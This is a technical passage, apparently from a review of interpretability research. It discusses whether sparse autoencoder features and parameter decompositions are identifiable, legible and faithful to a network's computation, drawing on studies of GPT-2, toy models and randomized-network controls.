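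Joshi and colleagues give the example of the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It provably recovers concepts that vary separately, but if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, it can't separate them. A person may still find the resulting feature easy to read. If all the positive reviews in a collection are about restaurants and all the negative ones are about films, the label "positive" may predict the feature perfectly, but "restaurant" will predict it equally well. Only a new kind of text, such as a positive film review, can show which label is wrong.

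A feature can thus pass every test of legibility without being identifiable, in which case the researcher is not justified in treating its label as a discovery about the network.

### Unique decompositions that are hard to read

Identifiability does not guarantee legibility either. Moran and Aragam cite PCA, whose factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. They ask whether people can interpret a factor and, if so, whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Identifiability only partly answers the first question and doesn't address the second. In genetics, researchers can interpret a factor if the genes that contribute to it share a biological function. A network's neurons rarely have known functions that could help in the same way. "Meaningful" also has no formal definition, and even "size" can refer to a physical object, a computer file or a population.

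Sparse coding can also produce a unique but awkward answer. Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions, one for sentiment (+1 for a positive review, −1 for a negative one) and one for topic (+1 for restaurants, −1 for films). All four kinds of review are equally common. An SAE that allows negative coefficients could use either these two directions or the two diagonals between them as its atoms.

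| Review | Activation vector | Code with sentiment and topic | Code with diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, restaurant | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Negative, film | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Positive, film | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Negative, restaurant | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |

The diagonals need one atom per review instead of two, and their coefficients add up to 1.41 instead of 2. No other pair of atoms can rebuild all four reviews with one atom each, so every perfectly trained run with that limit would return the diagonals. ICA would return sentiment and topic, because these are independent, unlike the diagonals. Each answer is unique under its own assumption, but "sentiment" is much easier to understand than "positive restaurant reviews as opposed to negative film reviews". Sparse coding misses the simpler description because every review has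 both a sentiment and a topic, so the sources are not sparse.

If the SAE had four atoms and allowed only positive coefficients, it could give each kind of review its own feature. These features would be unique and legible, but none of them would represent sentiment.

Moran and Aragam describe methods that use extra information, such as concept labels, to find meaningful factors. One method requires the factors to predict a known label, and another learns from data collected under different concepts. Such methods can be designed to make factors both identifiable and legible, but only for concepts someone has thought of in advance.

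### The case for expecting a link

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks which generalise have structure that people can understand, an idea they call explanatory optimism. Klindt and colleagues expect sparse coding to recover that structure. These ideas suggest why identifiable features might be legible. If networks and people both learn about the same sources in the world, and sparse coding recovers them, then people should often be able to name the features that every run finds.

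Explanatory optimism is a conjecture about what people can understand, which includes more than they can read from a few examples. People can understand the Fourier transform in the modular-addition network, but a person shown the inputs that activate one part of the network would probably not work it out in a few minutes. A network's method could also make sense as a whole even if its individual directions have no names, just as someone can understand how a clock works without knowing what a particular gear is for. Explanatory optimism could therefore be true even if many reproducible features fail the usual tests of legibility.

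The step from understandable structure to sparse coding is less secure. In the reviews example, sparse coding finds the diagonals even though the sources are sentiment and topic. Absorption, a more common problem, leaves a "starts with S" feature that misses some words that start with S. The argument makes a link between identifiability and legibility plausible, but the strength of that link depends on the data and the training objective.

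### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the legibility of features that recur across runs with that of features that do not. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, 64 of them active at a time. They used the same texts in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed.

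They then chose one SAE as the anchor and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its features:

p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a matching atom) / 95

Two atoms match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. A feature is stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other 95 SAEs (91 or more), and unstable if it has a match in at most 5% (four or fewer). Roughly half of the features were stable, and slightly under a tenth were unstable. Matching depends only on the atoms, so a stable feature may still fire on somewhat different inputs from run to run.

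#### The automated scores

A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a description of each feature from 15 passages. It then used the description to predict whether the feature fires in each of 14 other passages. Stable features scored higher overall and were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score.

That ratio may exaggerate the difference. A perfect score requires 14 correct answers, so a modest gap in accuracy can produce a large gap in perfect scores. Suppose all the passages are equally difficult, and the judge is right 89% of the time for stable features and 80% of the time for unstable ones. It would then score perfectly on 20% of the stable features (0.89¹⁴) and 4% of the unstable ones (0.80¹⁴), a ratio of about 4.4.

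The groups look more alike at a lower threshold of 0.7, which 6,547 stable and 1,020 unstable features exceeded. Gerasimov and colleagues give slightly different totals for the two groups in different places, so the share that passed is 77 to 89% for stable features and 64 to 78% for unstable ones. But 0.7 is a low threshold. By their account, only two of the 14 passages were chosen at random, and the other 12 were chosen for the feature's activity. If the feature fires in all 12, a judge that always answers "yes" scores 0.86.

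#### What the descriptions are about

The descriptions differ in content too. The table gives the share of descriptions that contain certain words, counting only features with scores above 0.7.

| Word in the description | Reappearance rate below 5% | 5 to 10% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
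| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. In a further test, GPT-5 was given 50 descriptions from each group, without being told what the groups meant, and then sorted 100 new ones with 88% accuracy.

This shows that stable and unstable features tend to respond to different things, but a feature for spelling is not necessarily harder to read. Most people could apply the rule "begins with Tor" more reliably than "words related to peace and calmness", which describes one of the stable features. A language model may find spelling rules harder than a person would, because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. Part of the gap in scores could therefore come from the judge. Gerasimov and colleagues did not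 use human raters, which could have tested this.

A description that mentions a substring is also poor evidence that a feature is unstable, because there are many more stable features. In the table, about 740 stable features have such a description (11.3% of 6,547), compared with about 400 unstable ones (38.9% of 1,020).

#### Firing rate as a confound

Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable features on 0.18%. Firing often may make a feature more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that frequent features tend to recur, and the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues predicts the same for frequent atoms. Frequency could also make features more legible, because common patterns are more likely to have names, and they provide more examples to choose from.

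If so, stable features would score higher even if stability had no effect on legibility. Suppose 80% of frequent features and 40% of rare features are legible, whether or not they are stable. If three-quarters of the stable features are frequent but only a quarter of the unstable ones are, the shares of legible features are

- stable: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%
- unstable: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

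Gerasimov and colleagues did allow for frequency in a different test, in which they removed four unstable features from the SAE's reconstructions for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. They describe no such adjustment for the interpretation scores. Comparing the scores of stable and unstable features that fire equally often would be a simple way to check whether frequency explains the gap.

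Despite the confound, someone who is only deciding which features to read first can use stability as a guide. The confound matters for the theoretical question of whether features are easier to read because the data determine them.

#### Selecting features for stability

In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, it reconstructed activation vectors about as well as a standard SAE. Its average automated interpretation score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the standard SAE, and its accuracy at recognising known concepts from a single feature was 0.673, compared with 0.656.

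This is better evidence than a comparison of features within one SAE, because the researchers changed the stability and then measured the scores. But the improvement is small, and they report no margin of error for it. Choosing the features that recur most often probably also favours those that fire often, so frequency could again explain the improvement.

High interpretation scores do not require stable features. Repeating the training on a GPT-2 with random weights made the share of stable features fall sharply, yet SAEs could still get high scores, in line with what Heap and colleagues had found for random networks.

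### Reproducible subspaces without labels

Unstable features have something in common across runs, even though the individual atoms differ. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many directions a set of atoms covers with the effective rank,

ER = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the table of atoms, divided by the sum of all the singular values. A singular value measures how far the atoms extend in one direction. If they extend equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the effective rank is 10. GPT-2's layer has 768 dimensions. The effective rank was about 620 for stable atoms and between 450 and 500 for equally large sets of unstable atoms.

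The main directions of the unstable atoms in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable atoms in others. Some overlap is inevitable, since even a random 450-dimensional subspace contains 59% of a vector's squared length on average. In a more convincing test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable atoms in one SAE from their directions, and it worked almost as well on the atoms of another. Its F1 score reached about 0.73 for atoms that never reappeared. If a tenth of the atoms are unstable, labelling all of them unstable gives an F1 score of 0.18.

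An unstable feature may be a poor substitute for sources that people could read if a better method separated them. In an artificial example with 100 sources in 32 dimensions, 20 of the sources share a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active, added that feature's atom to the part of the input the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and grouped the results into clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's atoms were. They caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real SAE.

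Treating the whole subspace as the unit makes the result more reproducible but much less legible. A region that covers 450 dimensions cannot be labeled the way a plane for the days of the week can.

### Readable neurons in different systems

If two systems learn from similar data and both recover individual sources, a neuron that represents a single source should have a counterpart in the other system. Zhou and Klindt tested this prediction on raw neurons, without SAEs. The true sources are unknown, so they used MIS, the automated version of the forced-choice test, to estimate how cleanly each neuron represents one source. They also found each neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in the other system. If the prediction is right, neurons with higher MIS should have closer matches.

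| Systems | Inputs | Do readable neurons have closer matches? |
|---|---|---|
| Four image networks | 50,000 photographs | Yes, in all 12 comparisons |
| Three language models | 100,000 single words | Yes, but the relation is weaker |
| Visual cortex of two macaques | 3,200 images | Correlations of 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.312) |

The 12 comparisons use every ordered pair of the four image networks, so they are not independent. But the networks include older convolutional designs and vision transformers, and matches are harder to obtain between such different systems than between two runs of the same SAE.

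The macaque results are not significant, which is weak evidence against the prediction. The recordings covered only 110 neurons in one animal and 58 in the other, so a correlation would have to be at least about 0.19 in the first or 0.26 in the second to reach significance. Measurement noise could also produce a positive correlation by itself, because a noisy neuron will seem unselective and correlate weakly with every other neuron.

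For the language models, the interpretability score requires a measure of how similar two words are. Zhou and Klindt took this measure from GPT-2's embeddings to avoid circularity, but GPT-2 is also one of the three models compared. Its neurons could score well partly because the similarity measure comes from the same network.

This is moderate evidence that readable neurons in image networks tend to reflect something that other networks also learn. The study tested neither SAE features nor repeated runs, so it does not show that reproducible SAE features are readable.

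### More reproducible SAEs and known concepts

Nelson and colleagues also tested their four SAE designs for Pythia-160M with *SAEBench*. The table shows the results next to the overlap of active atoms between runs.

| Version | Overlap of active atoms | Accuracy on known concepts | Removing a misleading cue | Selective effect on one concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.398 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
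| AbsTopK | 0.631 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.526 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| The same with multi-step encoder | 0.375 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The accuracy column shows how well simple classifiers can use the SAE's features to recognise concepts chosen in advance. Accuracy hardly changes, even though AbsTopK codes overlap far more between runs than TopK codes do. The last two columns show the effects of setting features to zero. One measures whether this stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and the other whether it affects the classifier for one concept without disturbing the rest. TopK is best at removing a misleading cue, but Nelson and colleagues suspect that the test favours it, because a coefficient of zero clearly means "absent" only if coefficients cannot be negative.

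These results provide no evidence that greater reproducibility makes known concepts easier to find. They also provide little evidence about whether a typical feature is legible, because a dictionary could have excellent features for a few dozen chosen concepts and thousands of others that nobody can describe. *SAEBench* includes an automated interpretation score, which Gerasimov and colleagues used, but Nelson and colleagues do not report it in their comparison and collected no human ratings.

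That score would be especially useful for AbsTopK, whose negative coefficients mean a reader has to explain two sets of examples for each feature. This is easy if one set is formal language and the other is informal, but harder if one is positive restaurant reviews and the other is negative film reviews. Signed coefficients could therefore improve identifiability while making some features harder to read.

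### Examples of all four combinations

None of these three studies asked people to rate stable and unstable features. Such a study would need to pair each stable feature with an unstable one that fires equally often and responds to similar things, such as the beginnings of words. Participants could then predict where each feature fires in new texts, without knowing which features are stable.

Even if such a study found a strong link between identifiability and legibility, some identifiable features would still be illegible and some legible features would not be identifiable. In the table, "identifiable" means statistically identifiable.

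| | Legible | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifiable** | A GPT-2 feature for "so as to" and similar expressions, which recurs in nearly every SAE | The first principal component of a layer, if it is a fixed mixture of several sources |
| **Not identifiable** | A GPT-2 feature for words that begin with "Tor", which is missing from nearly every other SAE | A direction found by a linear autoencoder, which is an arbitrary mixture that can change with every run |

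An absorbed feature, such as the one for "starts with S", is neither clearly legible nor clearly illegible, because it is easy to name but hard to predict when it will activate.

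## Whether a decomposition describes the network's own computation

A feature can recur in every run and have an obvious label without being a quantity the network computes with. Suppose an image model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into about fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its last thirty layers draw an animal with those traits. Nothing in the last thirty layers is specific to giraffes. If a researcher sets the fifty numbers to values that suit a unicorn, the model draws a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

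An SAE trained on those last layers may still return a "giraffe" feature, an "elephant" feature and, with a larger dictionary, a "fat giraffe" feature. We can see why in a simplified case with only size and furriness, where every giraffe gives a multiple of the activation vector (5, 1) and every sheep a multiple of (1, 5). Atoms for size and furriness need two coefficients per animal, while atoms for "giraffe" and "sheep" need one. Since all the data lie on two lines, the animal dictionary is the only two-atom dictionary that rebuilds every input exactly from a single atom, and it is also easy to read.

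The animal dictionary also leads to wrong predictions. If a researcher raises the size of a sheep from 1 to 5, the activation vector becomes (5, 5), which the dictionary describes as 0.83 "giraffe" plus 0.83 "sheep". Someone who trusted the labels would expect two animals or a cross between them, but the model draws a huge sheep.

The problem may be milder in a language model, which handles a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time. One dictionary has to cover all the tasks, and fifty features for drawing take up less of it than a thousand features for individual animals. Training may therefore keep the fifty, though this becomes less likely as the dictionary grows.

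### Tests of faithfulness

A decomposition is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network itself computes. Researchers test this by changing the network's activity while it runs and comparing the result with what the decomposition predicts.

#### Ablation

Ablation removes one part, often by setting its coefficient to zero, and measures how much the output changes. A large change shows that the output depended on something in that part, but not that the network uses the part as a unit. For example, removing "giraffe" from the vector (5, 1) sets both size and furriness to zero. The label can then appear to be confirmed, because removing the two together ruins drawings of giraffes and has no effect on drawings of sheep.

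A small change in the output after an ablation is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting one node to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ablates one node at a time might conclude that neither matters, but setting both to zero makes the output always 0. Real networks have similar redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found that other components made up for the ones they had removed, and called this the "hydra effect".

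The result can also depend on whether the part is replaced with zero, its average value or its value on another input.

#### Replacing activations with reconstructions

Another test replaces a layer's activation vectors with the decomposition's reconstructions and runs the rest of the network as usual. If the network predicts much worse, the reconstructions have lost information that later layers use.

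A small increase in loss can mean a large drop in performance. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) express a loss as the share of the original training the network needed to reach it. For their small language model, an increase from 2.71 to 2.84 is equivalent to undoing 73% of the training. They also cite a case in which an SAE with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of the compute.

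Like reconstruction error, this test can't distinguish between dictionaries that give the same reconstructions, so the animal dictionary and the size-and-furriness dictionary both pass perfectly.

Replacements can also pass by correcting one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, the neurons between the attention layers, with transcoders. These are sparse networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. One group was trained on the original network's activations, and the other on activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. When each group was tested on the kind of activations it was trained on, the smallest increase in loss was 0.18 for the first group and 0.32 for the second. With the conditions swapped, the increases were about 2.9 to 3.5 for the first group and 1.6 to 2.2 for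 the second. A transcoder that reproduced its layer exactly would score about the same in both conditions.

#### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what a part represents. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the part's value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions for which the prediction is correct.

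Swapping node values resolves the example with two copying nodes. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to the value it has when X is 1, the output becomes 1. An explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, so it fails. The explanation that mentions only A fails when the researcher changes B instead. Only the explanation with both nodes passes every swap.

The result depends on which swaps the researcher tries. Copying the whole activation vector from a giraffe to a sheep makes the model draw a giraffe, as both dictionaries predict. Copying only the size gives the huge sheep, which the animal dictionary's labels do not predict. Two incompatible explanations can also have equally high IIA. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find explanations even in random networks. One reason is that a sufficiently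 flexible rule for locating a variable in the activations can itself do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

In a large network, nobody can check how many other explanations would have passed the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

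A network can compute XOR in several ways. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then outputs 1 if either holds. An explanation has to identify which algorithm the network uses and which neurons carry the intermediate results.

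Méloux and colleagues compare two search strategies:

- The circuit-first strategy ("where-then-what") looks for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that gives the right outputs by itself. The researcher then assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in it. The circuit has to match the full network on every input, and each gate has to be consistent with the neuron's activations.
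- The algorithm-first strategy ("what-then-where") starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that carry its intermediate results. Every interchange intervention has to give the predicted output, for an IIA of 1.

The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways after the researchers discarded redundant mappings.

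When the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanations. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

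Some of this variety comes from forcing every neuron to be a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. With a threshold of 0.25 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a threshold of 0.75 it is an AND gate. These count as incompatible interpretations, but both are coarse descriptions of a neuron that adds its inputs. So the larger numbers don't mean that a network has hundreds of thousands of deeply different explanations. The two XOR algorithms that both reached an IIA of 1 are harder to dismiss, because their intermediate steps differ.

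Toy networks may also allow an unusually large number of explanations. When a network had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, though only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, joined to all the earlier layers, gives a valid circuit for the whole network. The problem therefore persists in a larger network and with real data, although the networks tested are still far from language models.

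#### Prediction and control as the goal

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network's behavior. Their example is a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions activate pathways the network does not normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation still allows prediction and control.

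Asking a decomposition for correct predictions instead of the true mechanism lowers the standard only if the required predictions are limited. The animal dictionary predicts drawings of giraffes and sheep perfectly but is useless for drawings of unicorns. Requiring predictions for every possible change to the network is nearly as demanding as requiring the true mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations will be enough for researchers who want a single explanation. They question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node. They see more promise in stricter causal criteria that also require researchers to account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

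### Controls and sets of explanations

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability needs similar checks on its methods.

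#### Random networks as controls

The basic check is to apply the same method to a network that cannot contain the mechanism, such as one with the same architecture and random weights. Heap and colleagues' SAEs for random networks are an example. The paper turns this comparison into a significance test. If T is the score of the explanation, and the method also produces scores for B randomized networks, then

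p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If seven of 100 randomized networks do as well as the trained one, p is 8/101, or 0.079. If none does, p is 1/101, or 0.0099.

The paper applies the test to linear probes like those for first letters. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words themselves, so a probe can succeed even if the network has computed nothing.

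A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160M and randomized only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and probes on the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the word vectors and, by the end, significantly better than those on the random layers. The network therefore adds to what its word vectors contain about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

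Each control tests something different. For example, randomizing a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, while shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted any labels. None of the controls would reveal the problem with the "giraffe" feature, because a trained network probably does separate giraffes from sheep better than a random one. Controls can show that a finding depends on training, but not that the researcher has divided the network into the right parts.

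#### Explanation as statistical inference

To deal with that harder problem, the paper treats an explanation as something a researcher estimates from data. The researcher has to make three choices: the questions the explanation should answer (with a weight μ for each), the set E of explanations to consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

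Familiar scores such as IIA are special cases. IIA equals 1 − L(e) if the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The task is identifiable if, apart from harmless changes, only one explanation in E has the smallest error.

The two copying nodes show why the choice of questions matters. If the only question is what the network outputs for each X, then A alone, B alone and both together all have zero error. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves A and B tied, and no reasonable preference can break the tie because the two nodes are interchangeable. Adding questions about the effect of setting A or B to 1 leaves only the explanation with both nodes. More generally, if some explanation has zero error on every question, adding questions cannot enlarge the set of explanations with zero error.

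When several explanations fit equally well, the paper proposes that researchers report all of them. For the copying nodes, they would report that either node is sufficient by itself, which is true and more informative than naming only one.

The proposal is harder to follow for the XOR network, because nobody would read a list of 45,000 explanations. A researcher could instead report what all the explanations have in common, which Joshi and colleagues would call the identifiable part. But in a large network nobody can list all the explanations, and the paper acknowledges that finding interventions to narrow them down is an open problem. Researchers can at least repeat an analysis with different seeds, data and settings and report how much the explanation changes.

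The paper shares the pragmatic aim of prediction and control, but argues that useful explanations need the same checks. Without a control or an estimate of uncertainty, a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives, as when an fMRI analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Activation vectors reflect the data as well as the network, which is why an SAE can find a giraffe feature in a model that uses only size and furriness. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which treats all the weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components P₁ to P_C, each with as many entries as θ. A component can therefore include weights from several layers.

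#### The objective

The method rests on the idea that a network doesn't need all its mechanisms for every input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should make no difference to a question about tax law. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

| Term | What training makes small |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ‖θ − Σ P_c‖², the difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components |
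| Minimality | D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ)), the difference between the network's output for an input x and its output with weights κ, the sum of only the most important components for x |
| Simplicity | Σ ‖λ‖ₚᵖ over the components in κ, where λ lists the singular values of a component's weight matrices and p is below 1 |

APD finds the most important components for an input by using gradients to estimate how strongly each one affects the output. The simplicity term favors matrices with few nonzero singular values. The simplest possible matrix has only one, so it reads one input direction and writes one output direction.

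Each term rules out a different useless decomposition. The first prevents the components from imitating the network's behaviour with entirely different weights. The second rules out a list of individual neurons, many of which would be polysemantic. The third prevents the whole network from counting as one component. Braun and colleagues base the terms on description length, which Ayonrinde and colleagues used to choose a dictionary size for SAEs.

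"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in the tests above, requiring only that the components add up to the network's weights. An arbitrary division of the weights would also meet that requirement. Whether each component is a real part of the computation depends on the other two terms.

#### A toy model with a known answer

Braun and colleagues tested APD on the toy model of superposition that fits five features into two dimensions. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only one feature is active, the network needs only that feature's column, so the natural components are five matrices that each keep one column and set the rest to zero.

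APD recovered the directions of the true columns almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between each true column and its best match was 0.998, though the learned columns were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were about 6% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not have succeeded on the smaller model, because it returns at most two components for a matrix with two rows. However, APD's training was brittle on that model and worked only after an adjustment to how APD estimated importance.

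#### Scaling to a language model

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same three properties with less compute. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and trains a second network to estimate which pieces are needed for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues extended this method to adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

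VPD justifies its stricter version of minimality with the example of a lookup table. Suppose a researcher invents one component for each training input, chosen so that it alone reproduces the network's output for that input, then adds one more so that the components sum exactly to the network's weights. Each input then needs only one component, but the components don't describe how the network works.

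To exclude such answers, VPD requires that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, fully or partly. If piece c reads direction v_c and writes direction u_c, the altered weight matrix is

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

Here g_c is the estimated importance of the piece for the current input, from 0 to 1. The output must stay nearly the same both when m_c is chosen at random and when a search picks the values that change the output most. The lookup table fails this test because its pieces for other inputs interfere when they are partly switched on. Other terms in the objective keep the importances low, penalize pieces that are important for many inputs, and keep the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

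The decomposition had about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token. Random partial removals raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversarial search did much more damage. The altered output had a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 (0 means no difference). Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, since a search can exploit tiny effects that no ordinary input would reveal, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

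#### Whether the pieces are unique

Different sets of pieces can add up to the same weights, just as different dictionaries can have the same reconstruction error, so only the terms for minimality and simplicity can single out one set.

The drawing model shows that these criteria don't always single out the right decomposition. Suppose again that the data contain only giraffes, at (5, 1), and sheep, at (1, 5). A weight matrix that reads size and furriness can then be split into two other pieces. One reads 5 × size − furriness, which is zero for every sheep, and the other reads 5 × furriness − size, which is zero for every giraffe. The two pieces add up to the original matrix, each animal needs only one, and removing the other has no effect. They would score better on VPD's objective than pieces for size and furriness, because every animal needs both of those.

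With a thousand varied animals and fifty variables, a piece that responds to only one animal is generally impossible, because no direction gives zero for the other 999 and a nonzero value for that one. The decomposition then has no "giraffe" piece, but it may not have a "size" piece either. If every animal needs all fifty variables, many ways of remixing the fifty pieces satisfy the objective equally well. The strict removal test helps only where different inputs use different parts of the network.

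Bushnaq and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in their random seed. They matched each direction with its closest counterpart in another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer | 0.81 |
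| Transcoders trained on the network's final output | 0.44 |

The figure for whole pieces is lower partly because the cosine between two pieces is the cosine between their read directions times the cosine between their write directions. Even so, VPD is less reproducible than ordinary transcoders and about as reproducible as transcoders trained, like VPD, on the network's final output. The random seed therefore affects a decomposition of the weights, as it does with SAEs.

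The number of pieces VPD uses is more stable than the pieces themselves. When its capacity was increased eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity. The researchers take this as evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting. In a second test, only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of transcoder features. This result is less convincing because pieces that rarely match at all across runs will also rarely match twice.

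#### Whether people can read them

Many of the pieces seem to have simple roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to "and", "or", "but" and "&". To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues used a version of the intrusion task from topic models, in which a language model has to find the one example that does not activate a piece. VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. This result holds only when cases where a piece's estimated importance was below 0.1 are excluded, which drastically improved the scores. The study had no human readers, and the automatic labels sometimes omitted the main pattern. For example, two pieces respond mostly near the start of a text, but their labels did not mention position.

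Predicting the effect of changing a piece is a more demanding test. The researchers found a piece that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon, and rewrote its output direction by hand to favor the letter "o", as in ":o". The model then produced "o" more often. Compared with this edit, conventional fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere, while fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer in both places. The researchers chose this behavior because only a few pieces seemed to control it, so the experiment shows that such an edit can work, but not how often it would.

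## Choosing a decomposition for a purpose

A method that suits finding a direction for a known concept may be useless for discovering which concepts matter, and vice versa. A researcher who wants to know when a model is writing about baseball already has the concept, and can collect texts with and without baseball to find a direction for it. Someone investigating why a model gives some customers worse advice doesn't yet know the cause, so they can't collect examples of it and need a list of candidate concepts to look through.

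### Building known concepts into the assumptions

The uniqueness theorems for ICA and sparse coding are about recovering every source. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to recover only the concepts that someone has chosen, using collections of data filtered by those concepts. The other hidden variables can remain unknown.

In this set-up, hidden variables z produce the data through x = f(z), where f can be highly nonlinear. A concept is a linear map A, and an input satisfies the concept with value b if Az = b. For photographs, "red" could be a map with a single row a, where a·z measures how red the object is. "Small dark red objects" needs two rows, one for redness and one for size.

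Suppose someone selects photographs from a large archive by redness. People judge redness imperfectly, so their estimate is a·z plus some Gaussian noise with variance σ². The photographs they select for redness b then have the density

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(a·z − b)² / 2σ²)

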